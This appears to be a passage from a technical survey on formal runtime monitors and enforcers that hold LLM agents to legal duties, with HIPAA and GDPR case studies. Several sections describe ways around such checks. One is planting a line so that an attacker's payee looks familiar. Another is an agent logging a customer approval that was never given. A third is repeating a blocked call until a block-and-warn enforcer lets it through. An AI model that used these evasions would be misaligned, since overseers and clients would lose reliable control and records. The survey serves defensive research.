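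Governatori adds that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic. If a remedied breach counts as legal, and "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", then the breach is also permitted. Adding operators for duty and permission is therefore not enough to solve the problem.

### Exceptions and defeasible rules

Suppose a client asks the adviser agent to send a statement to the client's accountant. Nobody thought of this when writing D6, so the monitor reports a leak. The firm can add the exception to the prohibition:

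$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{sent} \rightarrow \mathit{requested}).$$

Later it discovers that impostors make such requests and adds another condition:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathit{sent} \rightarrow (\mathit{requested} \wedge \mathit{verified})\big).$$

Both formulas are correct, but each change meant rewriting the original rule. In a manual with hundreds of duties, one new permission may require changes to many formulas.

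Defeasible logic keeps the original rule and adds others that can override it. The firm would have three rules, in increasing order of priority:

1. Sending client data outside is forbidden.
2. If the client requested it, sending is permitted.
3. If nobody has verified the requester's identity, sending is forbidden.

A conclusion stands if some applicable rule supports it and outranks every applicable rule against it. For a request from a verified client, rules 1 and 2 apply, and rule 2 prevails. If the requester is unverified, rule 3 also applies and prevails over rule 2. Governatori's *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) describes Regorous, a compliance checker in this tradition based on a method he developed with Sadiq. Regorous distinguishes types of obligation, prohibition, permission and violation, and the paper illustrates each with a real legal provision.

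Defeasible logic can only apply exceptions that someone has written down. Until someone adds rule 2, it forbids the email to the accountant, just as the LTLf formula does. Its advantage is that the firm can add the exception without changing the old rule.

Monitoring is also harder because new information can reverse a conclusion. If the identity check fails an hour after the email went out, the conclusion may change from "permitted" to "forbidden", but an LTLf monitor's permanent verdict never changes. The firm therefore has to decide whether to judge the agent by the facts available when it acted or by those that emerged later.

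One practical arrangement is to run the defeasible rules whenever data is about to leave and record the answer as a label. The monitor then checks

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{sent} \rightarrow \mathit{sending\ permitted}).$$

The automaton still has only two states, however many exceptions there are, and the extra computation happens only when the agent sends something. But readers can no longer tell from the formula what the exceptions are.

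### Dyadic deontic logic and the EU AI Act

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a different problem in standard deontic logic, where $\mathrm{OB}\,p$ means that $p$ is obligatory. Suppose the firm also wants its agent not to report leaks that never happened:

1. $\mathrm{OB}\,\neg\mathit{sent}$
2. $\mathit{sent} \rightarrow \mathrm{OB}\,\mathit{told}$
3. $\mathrm{OB}(\neg\mathit{sent} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{told})$
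4. $\mathit{sent}$

Lines 1 and 3 imply $\mathrm{OB}\,\neg\mathit{told}$, because in this logic whatever follows from obligatory things is also obligatory. Lines 2 and 4 imply $\mathrm{OB}\,\mathit{told}$. Each of the four statements is reasonable, but together they require the agent both to tell the client and not to tell the client, which the logic rules out as a contradiction.

Dyadic deontic logic attaches a condition to the obligation itself. $\mathrm{OB}(\mathit{told} \mid \mathit{sent})$ means that telling the client is obligatory given a leak. The version by Carmo and Jones also distinguishes ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the agent leaks nothing and has nothing to report. After a leak, its actual obligation is to tell the client, and this no longer contradicts the ideal.

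Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, looked for duties that arise from a breach in the Act. Under Article 20, if providers of high-risk AI systems have reason to consider that a system they have put on the market breaks the Act, they must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty depends on what the provider believes or has reason to believe, and the belief may be mistaken. Under Article 36, the duty falls on a different party from the one in breach. When a body that certifies AI systems fails in its obligations, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

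LTLf can't directly represent belief or responsibility. A firm could record an alarm from its security software and require $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{alarm} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{told})$, so that the duty begins when the firm learns of a leak. But "reason to consider" also covers a firm that ignored obvious signs, which an alarm label won't capture. A violated formula also doesn't identify who broke the duty.

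Lawniczak tested some of the proposed logics in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Standard deontic logic was enough for parts of Article 5, which prohibits certain AI practices, and dyadic logic worked for selected contrary-to-duty obligations. Logics that specify who must act were harder to use, and the software found no model to confirm the consistency of one that also covers time. The models it found for two extensions of dyadic logic had at most two possible worlds for one extension and one for the other.

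The experiments did not cover beliefs, time, exceptions or vague terms. They also checked what follows from the statute in example situations rather than reading an agent's trace step by step, so they give little evidence of how much computation a deontic logic would need at run time. A monitor for D6 alone can do without one. After a leak, progression leaves $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{told}$ in the residual formula, so the monitor can report what the agent must still do.

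### Conflicts between duties

When a client complains and then objects to human involvement, as in the earlier example, D3 and the firm's promise not to hand over are permanently violated together, although neither is permanently violated on its own. De Giacomo and colleagues define a conflict as exactly this combination of verdicts. In their motivating example, each clinical guideline is written for a patient with one illness, so two guidelines may contradict each other for a patient with two.

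If $\varphi$ is the duty that should take priority and $\psi$ is the other, their preference metaconstraint is

$$\langle \mathit{re}_{\varphi \wedge \psi}\rangle\,\mathit{true} \rightarrow \varphi,$$

where $\mathit{re}_{\varphi \wedge \psi}$ describes the runs that permanently violate the two duties together. Suppose the firm gives its promise priority. Once the client objects, the monitor reports "temporarily satisfied" as long as nobody hands the conversation over. The firm has to choose the priority in advance, and for a conflict among $n$ duties, it has to choose which $n-1$ to keep.

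Other systems record the conflict instead of resolving it. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) tracks the state of each norm as events arrive, so it can detect when an action is both obligatory and prohibited. *A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications* (2021) attaches a reason to every obligation. Its test case is an ancient paradox about a law student who must pay his teacher once he wins his first case. The teacher sues him for the fee. If the student wins, the contract requires him to pay but the verdict does not; if he loses, the verdict requires him to pay but the contract does not. Combining standard deontic logic with linear temporal logic produces a contradiction, whereas the logic with reasons remains consistent. Logging such reasons would help a compliance officer, because the log could show that D3 requires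 a handover and that the firm's promise forbids it.

### AgenticRei

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, June 2026) applies deontic rules to language-model agents. Its prototype, AgenticRei, intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. A rule engine outside the language model then permits or prohibits the action, and denies anything that no rule explicitly permits.

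The policy language has four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. Policy writers can also state which of two rules takes priority. In the main example, a payments agent may not make high-value payments alone. Approval from a named treasury authority overrides this prohibition but creates an obligation to file a report within 15 days. If the recipient belongs to an exempt class, a dispensation removes that obligation. The engine also applies a rule about a category to everything classified under it, so a ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results once someone has classified them as protected health information.

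LTLf has no separate notion of a dispensation or a priority, but it can express their combined effect for a fixed set of rules. The reporting duty, without its deadline, is

$$\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{approved\ payment} \wedge \neg\mathit{exempt}) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{report}\big).$$

AgenticRei's advantage is that it keeps each part as a separate rule, so an auditor can see which rule prevailed and the firm can change one without rewriting the others.

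Separate rules are still easy to get wrong. As printed, the payments policy has no rule permitting ordinary payments. The engine denies anything that no rule permits, so it would block even a small payment unless the treasury had approved it. The obligation to report also applies to every approved payment, although the accompanying text limits it to those above a reporting threshold. Both errors concern permissions and their conditions, which supports Governatori's view that a formalisation can't treat permissions as an afterthought.

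In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, mostly spent on communication between programs. This is fast enough to check every tool call. However, Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the system with example policies and do not measure how often it prevents breaches by a working agent. The prototype also only simulates credential verification.

AgenticRei evaluates one action at a time, and its rule base holds no record of the session. It could enforce D1 only if other software reported whether the agent had already obtained the client's profile. The engine records new obligations, sets deadlines and raises an alert when a deadline passes, but it can't make the agent fulfil the obligations. Joshi and colleagues are working on having the recipient issue a signed confirmation as proof of fulfilment.

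D6 only partly fits this design. In AgenticRei's examples, obligations arise from permitted actions. The engine would block a prohibited email, so there would be no breach to report. But if client data escaped through a channel that the engine doesn't intercept, the engine would never create the obligation to tell the client.

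## Blocking or correcting an action before it takes effect

A monitor that reads completed steps can report that the agent ordered Fund A without disclosing the commission, but by then the client owns the fund. To prevent the purchase, software has to hold the order until the monitor has tested it, a technique called runtime enforcement. An enforcer tests the call that the agent has proposed, whereas TRAC's interventions respond to violations predicted from sampled continuations.

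### Testing a proposed call

*Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) divides an enforcer into two parts. The first intercepts each attempted action and turns it into an event. The second checks the event against the policy and sends back a command, which the first carries out.

Let $w$ be the trace so far and $a$ the proposed call. The call may proceed if

$$\exists v:\ w\,a\,v \models \varphi,$$

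that is, if some continuation $v$, possibly an empty one, still satisfies the duty. The enforcer therefore refuses only those calls that would produce the verdict "permanently violated". A refused call has no effect, so the trace remains $w$. Here is how this works for D1 (profile before recommendation) and D2 (commission before order).

| Proposed call | Relevant record | Response |
|---|---|---|
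| recommend Fund A | no profile | refuse under D1 |
| read profile | no profile | let through |
| recommend Fund A | profile obtained | let through |
| disclose costs of Fund B | no disclosure | let through |
| order Fund A | costs of Fund B disclosed | refuse under D2 |
| disclose costs of Fund A | costs of Fund B disclosed | let through |
| order Fund A | costs of both funds disclosed | let through |

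Each refusal includes a reason, so the agent can try something else. Before a call runs, the record contains its name and arguments but not its result, so the label "profile obtained" should be set only after the profile service returns the profile. If the call alone were enough to set the label, a failed read would allow every later recommendation.

An enforcer can also correct an argument, refer the call to a person, or have the model generate a different call. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step in the run, which a policy has to request at the right moment and with the right information. They warn that a fleet of agents can produce more requests than people can review, and that reviewers under time pressure may approve whatever they see.

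Recommendations typed into the chat are harder to control. The enforcer has to hold each message until the labeller has labelled it, which delays every answer. A labelling mistake also does more harm than in an audit, because it can cause the enforcer to block a legitimate answer to the client.

### Duties that refusal can enforce

In 2000, as *VIGIL* recounts, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that an enforcer whose only power is to halt the run can enforce only safety properties.

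D1 is a safety property. Every violation begins at a particular step, the premature recommendation, and a run that stops just before that step complies. Under D3, the duty to pass on complaints, a run is in violation from the complaint until the handover, so halting it in between would make the violation final. The test also gives no reason to block the agent's calls in the meantime, such as searching for funds or answering questions, because a handover could still follow each one.

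The version of D3 with a recorded $\mathit{close}$ event is a safety property, and an enforcer could satisfy it by refusing to close the session while a complaint is open. But this only keeps the session open and does not send the complaint to anyone. If the client leaves, the agent may make no further call for the enforcer to refuse.

### Suppressing and causing events

Later theory gave enforcers more powers. An edit automaton, a standard model, can suppress a single event and let the run continue, and it can also insert events. Insertion makes D3 enforceable because, when the session is about to close with a complaint open, the enforcer can call the handover tool itself and then allow the session to close.

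Insertion can also satisfy a formula in a way that defeats the duty. Basin and colleagues illustrate this with consent under the GDPR. Their formula says that whoever uses data $d$ about user $u$ for purpose $p$ needs a consent that the user has not revoked:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall u\,\forall d\,\forall p.\ \big(\mathit{use}(d,p) \wedge \mathit{personal}(d,u)\big) \rightarrow \big(\neg\mathit{revoke}(u,p)\ \mathsf{S}\ \mathit{consent}(u,p)\big).$$

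Unlike C-Trace's consent predicate, this formula would no longer hold after consent is withdrawn. If an application is about to use data without consent, the enforcer can make the formula true by suppressing the use or by writing a consent event into the record. The formula does not distinguish between the two, but consent that software produces is not freely given. The policy therefore has to state what the enforcer may do with each kind of event. In this example, the enforcer may suppress uses of data but only observe consents and revocations.

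The adviser agent's firm would need a similar list. Recommendations and orders go through the firm's tools, so the enforcer may suppress them. It may cause a handover, because the duty requires passing on complaints. Complaints and agreements are the client's own acts, so the enforcer may only observe them.

Reading a profile and disclosing a commission are less obvious cases. If the agent proposes to recommend Fund A without reading the client's profile, the enforcer could fetch the profile and then allow the recommendation. This would satisfy D1's formula, but the model would have chosen the fund before seeing the profile. Refusing the call is better, because the agent then has to make the recommendation again with the profile in view. Similarly, the enforcer could disclose a commission and place the order a millisecond later, which would satisfy D2's formula without giving the client time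 to reconsider. The firm could instead have the enforcer refuse the order, or send the disclosure and hold the order until the client replies, though D2 would need an extra condition to require waiting for a reply.

To enforce a deadline, an enforcer must be able to act even when the agent has not proposed a call. In an example from Basin and colleagues, a user asks for their personal data to be deleted, and this must happen within 30 days. Two of their tools, WhyEnf and EnfGuard, can cause the deletion shortly before the deadline if the application has not already deleted the data. The same method would work for the version of D3 that allows 48 hours for a handover.

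Before a run starts, these tools check whether the permitted interventions can enforce the formula. A rule that every client must confirm their profile once a year would fail this check, because only the client can confirm it. No algorithm can decide this for every formula in first-order temporal logic, so the tools accept only formulas of certain forms. Basin and colleagues report that these forms cover a large set of published policies. Checking added at most 15 milliseconds in three web applications that they adapted to an earlier enforcer, and at most 10 milliseconds in a later framework that enforces six central GDPR requirements. These delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

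### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built an enforcer called Agent-C that works while the model is writing its tool call. In its policy language, D2 could read

$$\mathrm{Before}\big(\mathit{order}(c,p),\ \mathit{true},\ \mathit{disclose}(c',p'),\ c = c' \wedge p = p'\big).$$

Agent-C translates such rules into first-order logic and adds the trace and the proposed call. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to check whether any continuation would comply. Because the solver checks all the rules together, Agent-C can also refuse a call after which two duties could not both be fulfilled, a conflict that TRAC may miss. If the solver can't find an answer, Agent-C refuses the call.

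How Agent-C retries after a refusal depends on the model. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard the text back to the tool's name and generate again from there, or discard just one argument if that argument has the wrong type. Commercial providers don't give outside software this control over generation, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again for a whole new call. When it runs out of attempts, it records an error, which is passed to the model at its next step.

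Rules can also refer to the state of the firm's databases. In one example, a customer wants a refund paid to a different account from the one used for the purchase. The conversation may not contain the original payment method, so Agent-C reads it from the order system, whose record serves as an attested field. Another rule requires the agent to identify the customer before reading an order. An identification counts only if the lookup succeeded and returned the order's owner.

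Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). They compared it with AgentSpec, which they configured to reject any call that broke one of its rules. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the percentage of runs that complied with the policy, and the second is the percentage that complied and completed the task.

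| Model and tasks | No enforcement | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 38 / 26 | 84 / 37 | 100 / 53 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35 / 17 | 79 / 39 | 100 / 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93 / 77 | not tested | 100 / 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70 / 42 | not tested | 100 / 44 |
| GPT-5, shop | 92 / 71 | not tested | 100 / 74 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71 / 38 | not tested | 100 / 43 |

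In another 17 shop scenarios, the simulated customer pursued a goal the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the goal in 29% of runs without enforcement, while no model completed it with Agent-C.

Agent-C's perfect compliance scores mainly confirm that the program implements its theorem, because Kamath and colleagues prove that every call it lets through keeps the trace compliant. The gain in task success also partly reflects how success is defined, since a run counts as successful only if it complied. Without enforcement, Qwen3-32B complied in 38% of the shop runs, so its success rate could not have exceeded 38%. In the more informative airline results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, enforcement raised compliance by 30 percentage points but task success by less than two, so preventing a violation rarely led to a completed task.

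The record can also contain approvals that the customer never gave. Some of the benchmark's policies require the customer's explicit approval, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to log it. An agent that calls the tool without asking the customer would still satisfy the enforcer. This is the problem Basin and colleagues describe, except that here the agent itself can produce the record of consent. A deployed system should take the approval from the customer's own click or message.

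Agent-C also makes tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C, compared with 409 under AgentSpec and 333 without enforcement. On the airline tasks, the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote 54% less text when Agent-C regenerated only part of a call than when it prompted the model again for the whole call, and the model completed slightly more tasks.

### Rules for single calls

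An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, some conditions to check and a response, such as asking the user before any deletion. This format works well for a ban on emailing client files to outside addresses, since the email and its recipient are enough to determine whether the action breaks the ban. Checking D2 also requires a list of the products whose costs the agent has disclosed to this client.

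*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the study of recorded attacks, acknowledges that some rule engines of this type keep state, and that enough custom code can make a rule depend on past events. It objects that developers have to write this code anew for each application, and that the code is then hard for others to audit or reuse. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, AgentSpec did not reliably make the agent identify a customer before taking other actions. However, Kamath's team wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have obtained better results.

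### Warnings, rollback and contracts

Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses to violations on seven models, using procedures made up of simple arithmetic tools. Both responses enforce only constraints that a finite sequence of steps can violate irreversibly. Under "block-and-warn", AgentLTL refuses the call and explains why, but lets it through if the model immediately repeats it exactly. Under "soft-block", repeating the call doesn't get it through, and the run ends after three violations of the same constraint.

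Elkoussy and Perez scored each run by the weighted share of constraints it satisfied, including required calls. Block-and-warn raised the average scores of five models and slightly lowered those of two that already scored well. Four models scored lower with soft-block than with either block-and-warn or no enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, scored 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 with block-and-warn and 0.53 with soft-block. Elkoussy and Perez explain that soft-block ends the run, which prevents the model from recovering from its mistakes.

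This is evidence that models respond to explanations, and they seldom insisted on a blocked call. But block-and-warn can't guarantee D2, because an agent could order Fund A without disclosing its commission simply by repeating the order. Soft-block can also do harm by stopping halfway through a procedure, which Elkoussy and Perez warn may leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the enforcer ends the run after the adviser agent has sold a client's old fund but before it has bought the new one, the client is left holding cash.

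*VIGIL* offers rollback as an alternative to blocking. A language model drafts formal policies from the written instructions in add-on packages for agents. Before each call, a solver checks the trace against these policies and identifies any step that violates them. The surrounding software can halt the run, ask the user, or restore a saved state and let the agent plan again. Restoring a saved state can undo changes to files in a sandbox, but it can't recall an email or reverse a trade.

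On 152 labelled agent runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its $F_1$ score, which combines these two measures, was 15.8 points higher than that of the strongest competing system. These results reflect errors in translation and labelling, which Agent-C's perfect compliance does not. In a study of 216 runs with published packages, VIGIL found 34 confirmed violations, including one that revealed a defect in NVIDIA's instructions. That study used stand-ins for outside programs, so it tested whether VIGIL recognises violations, with no real effects to prevent.

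*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes ContrAgent, which compiles LTLf formulas into automata before the run, so it needs no solver at each call. Each contract separates an assumption about the environment from a guarantee by the agent. For D1, the firm could assume that the profile service answers correctly and guarantee that the agent makes no recommendation before it has the profile. If the service fails, the contract attributes the problem to the environment, which helps an auditor decide who is responsible. The paper reports that ContrAgent is competitive with language-model judges, classifiers and other safeguards on four benchmarks and adds orders of magnitude less delay per call.

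ContrAgent blocks a call only if it would permanently violate an assumption or a guarantee. An open complaint leaves D3's contract "active", and the contract fails if the session ends without a handover. The other three systems treat duties to act similarly. AgentLTL and VIGIL check them at the end of the run, while Agent-C replaces the normal ending with one marked as an error if a required call is missing. All four would therefore report a missed D3 handover after the fact, and the firm would still need an enforcer that can cause the handover.

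### What recorded attacks can test

The study of recorded attacks applied five general rules, each requiring prior approval for a type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. Besides AgentDojo, it used STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that combine individually harmless calls into a harmful sequence. The rules flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of the STAC attacks and flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo. Three independently implemented monitors flagged exactly the same STAC attacks, so a programming error in any one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

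If the first alarm comes at the final harmful call, an enforcer that tests calls in advance can still refuse it, but a monitor that reads only completed calls is too late. In AgentDojo, the first alarm came at that call in 17.7% of the successful attacks and earlier in another 52.4%. In STAC, it came at the last step in 61.5% of the attacks and earlier in only 11.8%. Treating these attacks as preventable assumes that refusing a call ends the attack. In practice, the agent might try another route, and recorded runs can't show whether it would.

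The general rules raise too many false alarms to be used for automatic blocking. Because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, every payment looked unapproved, and the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs in banking, compared with 29.3% overall. The study suggests using such rules to select runs for human review, but at the banking rate, reviewers would face the flood of requests that Kaptein and colleagues warn about.

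Where the record allowed it, rules that compared values across steps distinguished attacks from harmless runs better. One of them checked whether a payee's details had appeared earlier in the trace. But an attacker who can plant text in material the agent reads can make a payee look familiar, and a single planted line defeated a simple version of the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting the details only from the lookup that produced them removed this weakness without reducing detection or adding false alarms. For D2, the equivalent precaution is to count a disclosure only if it appears in the disclosure tool's own record, and to ignore any other text claiming that one took place.

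The study had to correct its own labels. Its first version identified approvals by searching tool names for "ack", as in "acknowledge", so it wrongly counted tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals. In a live enforcer, this error would have allowed risky calls without approval.

The existing attack benchmarks therefore can't be used to measure how often an enforcer for D2 would block legitimate orders. Enforcing D2 requires a record of what the agent disclosed, to whom and, if disclosures expire, when. The study proposes a standard twelve-field record for future benchmarks. τ-bench is closer to the adviser's situation because its policies concern the order of steps in customer service, but Kamath and colleagues still had to add a way to record approvals.

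## How much of two privacy laws a monitor can check

Real statutes are longer than D1 to D6. Researchers have formalised large parts of two privacy laws, the Privacy Rule under HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the EU. Their results give a rough measure of how much of a statute a monitor can check.

### Objective and subjective predicates

An earlier project had translated all 84 of HIPAA's clauses about transmitting health information into first-order temporal logic. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, used this translation to check an organisation's logs after the fact. They distinguish objective predicates, which a program can decide from the log or by calculation, from subjective predicates, which need a person. Whether a hospital sent a message and whether the recipient is one of the patient's doctors are objective.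 HIPAA also allows a hospital to send a patient's information to a law enforcement agency if the hospital believes that the patient's death was suspicious. This condition is subjective, because a program can't in general determine what a hospital believes.

Some predicates can be subjective or objective depending on what is recorded. Whether a message contains Alice's medical record is subjective, because the message may be in ordinary language, but whether the sender tagged it as containing her record is objective. The tag can be wrong, though, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, so a program that relies on it checks something slightly different from what the law requires. If an AI agent writes both the message and the tag, the tag is not an attested field.

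In this model, a log gives each atom (a predicate applied to particular people, messages and times) one of three values: true, false or unknown. An atom may be unknown because it is subjective, it concerns the future, the information is on another server, or the log has gaps. Later information can change "unknown" to "true" or "false", but it can't change a value that is already true or false.

Garg and colleagues' algorithm, `reduce`, takes a formula and a log and returns a residual formula. It replaces each atom whose value the log determines with that value, keeps the other atoms, and simplifies the result. They prove that it terminates, that the residual is equivalent to the original on every extension of the log, and that the residual contains only atoms whose value the log doesn't determine. Progression also produces residual formulas, but it assumes that the labels determine the value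 of every proposition at the current step, so only obligations about the future remain. The residual formula from `reduce` can also contain unresolved questions about the past.

A clause about "every message" covers infinitely many possible messages, so the algorithm needs an objective condition, such as "the hospital sent it", to limit the search to finitely many log entries. Of the 84 clauses, 81 have such conditions. In the other three the condition is subjective, so Garg and colleagues treat the whole passage containing it as one subjective atom.

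### A reply on day 11

One of their examples, based on HIPAA, concerns a person's request for their own information. Someone in the records department must reply at the earliest feasible time, and no later than 30 days after the request. In the notation used for D2 and D3, with an interval for the deadline, this is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall p\,\forall t.\ \mathit{request}(p,t) \rightarrow \big(\neg\mathit{feasible}(p,t)\ \mathsf{U}_{[0,30]}\ \mathit{reply}(p,t)\big).$$

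Here $\mathit{reply}(p,t)$ means that someone in the records department sends person $p$ a message containing information $t$. Until that happens, it must not be feasible to reply. Garg and colleagues apply the formula to a log with four entries.

| Day | Log entry | What remains to check for Alice's request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing relevant | no request yet |
| 3 | Alice requests her medical record | a reply by day 33, with no earlier reply feasible |
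| 7 | nothing relevant | the same |
| 11 | Bob, from the records department, sends Alice message $M$ | the content of $M$, and whether an earlier reply was feasible |

On day 11 the program can establish that Bob works in the right department, that his message went to Alice, and that it met the deadline. The residual for this reply is

$$\mathit{contains}(M,\mathit{record}) \wedge \neg\mathit{feasible}(3) \wedge \neg\mathit{feasible}(7).$$

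An auditor must therefore read $M$ and decide whether the hospital could have replied on day 3 or day 7. The full residual also allows for another reply by day 33 and keeps the rule in force for other people's requests.

If the auditor decides that a reply was feasible on day 7, no later reply can satisfy the formula, because it would come after a day when replying was feasible. The result could change only if someone discovered an unrecorded reply from day 7 or earlier. A monitor that checked only the 30-day limit would have found the hospital compliant on day 11.

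The auditor has to consider days 3 and 7 only because the log has entries for them. The residual includes a condition for other days that may appear in later records, but if day 5 never appears, nobody has to decide whether a reply was feasible that day. A hospital with a sparse log would therefore face fewer questions than one with a detailed log. Daily clock entries, which MFOTL monitors need for deadlines anyway, would remove this advantage.

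### What the HIPAA counts mean

Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could decide every atom in 17 of the 84 clauses, and at least 80% of the atoms in another 24. They assume that organisations first make some changes, such as standardising their message formats. These changes would turn 402 of the 578 subjective atoms into objective ones. Garg and colleagues' clause-by-clause counts also show what a program could decide without the changes.

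| | Clauses as formalised | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms that a program can decide | 303 of 881 (34%) | 705 of 881 (80%) |
| Clauses in which it can decide every atom | 1 | 17 |
| Other clauses in which it can decide at least 80% | 0 | 24 |
| Clauses in which it can decide none | 8 | 6 |

The totals also don't show how unevenly the improvement is spread. Five long clauses contain 197 of the 402 atoms that the changes would make objective.

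An atom count says little about how often a person has to step in. Another example from the paper allows a hospital to send health information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented:

$$(\mathit{doctor} \wedge \mathit{treatment}) \vee \mathsf{Once}\,\mathit{consent}.$$

Garg and colleagues consider it subjective whether a stated purpose counts as treatment. Whatever the purpose, a message is lawful if the log contains a consent, and unlawful if there was no consent and the recipient is not the patient's doctor. A person has to judge the purpose only when the recipient is the doctor and the patient has not consented. How often this happens depends on the hospital, and Garg and colleagues say they would need real data to estimate how often each clause applies.

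The share of atoms that are objective can also overstate how much a monitor can decide. If a clause requires all ten of its atoms to be true and nine are objective, the share is 90%, but a person must still judge every case that passes those nine. The share also gives every atom the same weight, although checking whether a message contains a medical record may take a minute, while deciding whether a reply was feasible could require interviews with staff.

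Even so, the estimates support using `reduce` as an aid to auditors. It finds the relevant messages, removes the conditions it can decide from the log, and leaves specific questions about named people and dates. It can also act as a runtime monitor, but Garg and colleagues restrict this use to policies without subjective predicates or future obligations. In *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues present a follow-up algorithm that checks events as they arrive and stores summaries of the past where it can. On artificial logs, it ran up to 6.5 times as fast as `reduce` for HIPAA policies. Frequent checks therefore take less computing time, but auditors must still answer the subjective questions.

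### The monitorable articles of the GDPR

In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019) searched all 99 articles of the regulation for those that require one observable action in response to another.

| Their assessment | Articles |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to one organisation's compliance | 1–4, 6(2–4), 23, 51–84, 92–99 |
| Duties on the organisation, without observable system actions | 24–29, 31–50, 85–91 |
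| Content that needs interpretation | parts of 5, 7 and 13; 8, 10–12, 14, 16, 19, 20, 22, 30 |
| Expressible as a formula but not monitorable | 5(1)(c), 5(1)(e) |
| Monitorable | 6(1), 7(3), 13(1), 15(1), 17(1–2), 18(1–2), 21(1) |

The monitorable provisions come from only seven articles, but these are central. They cover the lawfulness of processing, withdrawal of consent, and people's rights to information, access, erasure, restriction and objection. Arfelt and colleagues add that breaches of these articles carry the highest fines.

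Some of the exclusions have little to do with logic. Arfelt and colleagues concentrate on actions that happen at scale, so the second group includes Articles 33 and 34, on notification after a data breach. The second half of D6 is also a notification duty, and a monitor can check it if the record shows the leak and the notice.

For Article 6(1), they require every use of data of class $d$ about person $u$ to follow a consent or a claim of other legal grounds:

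$$\mathit{use}(d,u) \rightarrow \mathsf{Once}\,\big(\mathit{consent}(u,d) \vee \mathit{grounds}(u,d)\big).$$

The formula for Article 7(3) adds that the person must not have withdrawn the consent since giving it. Requests for access and erasure have a 30-day deadline, as in

$$\mathit{erasure\ request}(d,u) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{[0,30]}\ \mathit{delete}(d,u).$$

These formulas leave out several legal questions. For example, Article 6(1) allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract, but $\mathit{grounds}$ records only that the organisation claimed a legal basis of this kind. Arfelt and colleagues say they can't verify whether the claim would hold up in court. The erasure formula also omits the conditions under which a person may demand deletion and the exceptions that allow an organisation to refuse.

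Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing, and Article 5(1)(e) limits storage to the time necessary. Arfelt and colleagues tried

$$\mathit{collect}(d,u) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{use}(d,u) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathit{collect}(d,u) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{delete}(d,u).$$

Neither formula sets a deadline, so no finite log can prove a violation. D3 has the same problem on endless runs. The formula for collection is also too strict. For example, an airline asks for an emergency contact to use only after an accident, so it usually deletes the contact unused.

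A time limit would make both formulas monitorable, but it wouldn't capture what "necessary" means. The airline's case shows that data can be necessary even if it is never used. Data can also be used unnecessarily, as when a shop uses a customer's date of birth to send a birthday greeting. C-Trace, which applied part of the GDPR to AI agents in 2026, relies on its whitelist instead.

### Violations in a foundation's log

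Arfelt and colleagues tested their formulas on one real log, from a Danish foundation that gives grants to lawyers and architects. It contained 12,151 events from 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. They translated each type of log entry into actions that the formulas mention and ran the monitor MonPoly on the result. It found 17 violations:

- In seven cases, an applicant's account number was in the system before the foundation had approved the grant.
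- In one case, the foundation paid out money without a recorded approval.
- In eight cases, applicants withdrew their applications but the foundation never deleted them.
- In one case, the log recorded a final payment after the application was marked complete.

The log predates the GDPR, so the foundation had no duty to comply. Arfelt and colleagues count even a late log entry as a true violation, because the regulation's text makes no exception for harmless mistakes.

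The translation table contains much of the legal judgement. It counts an approval as the legal ground for holding an account number, because the foundation needs the number only to pay successful applicants. All seven cases of account numbers held before approval depend on this judgement about what is necessary. Somebody who knew the foundation made it once, for every application, and the monitor then applied it consistently.

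The table can also cause the monitor to miss violations. It maps the log entry "applicant notified of rejection" to a deletion, because the foundation deletes rejected applications after notifying the applicants. If the foundation sent the notice but forgot to delete the file, the monitor would still record a deletion. The log contained no requests for access and no record of sharing data with others, so the test provides no evidence about the rights concerning access or sharing.

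### Enforcing the GDPR

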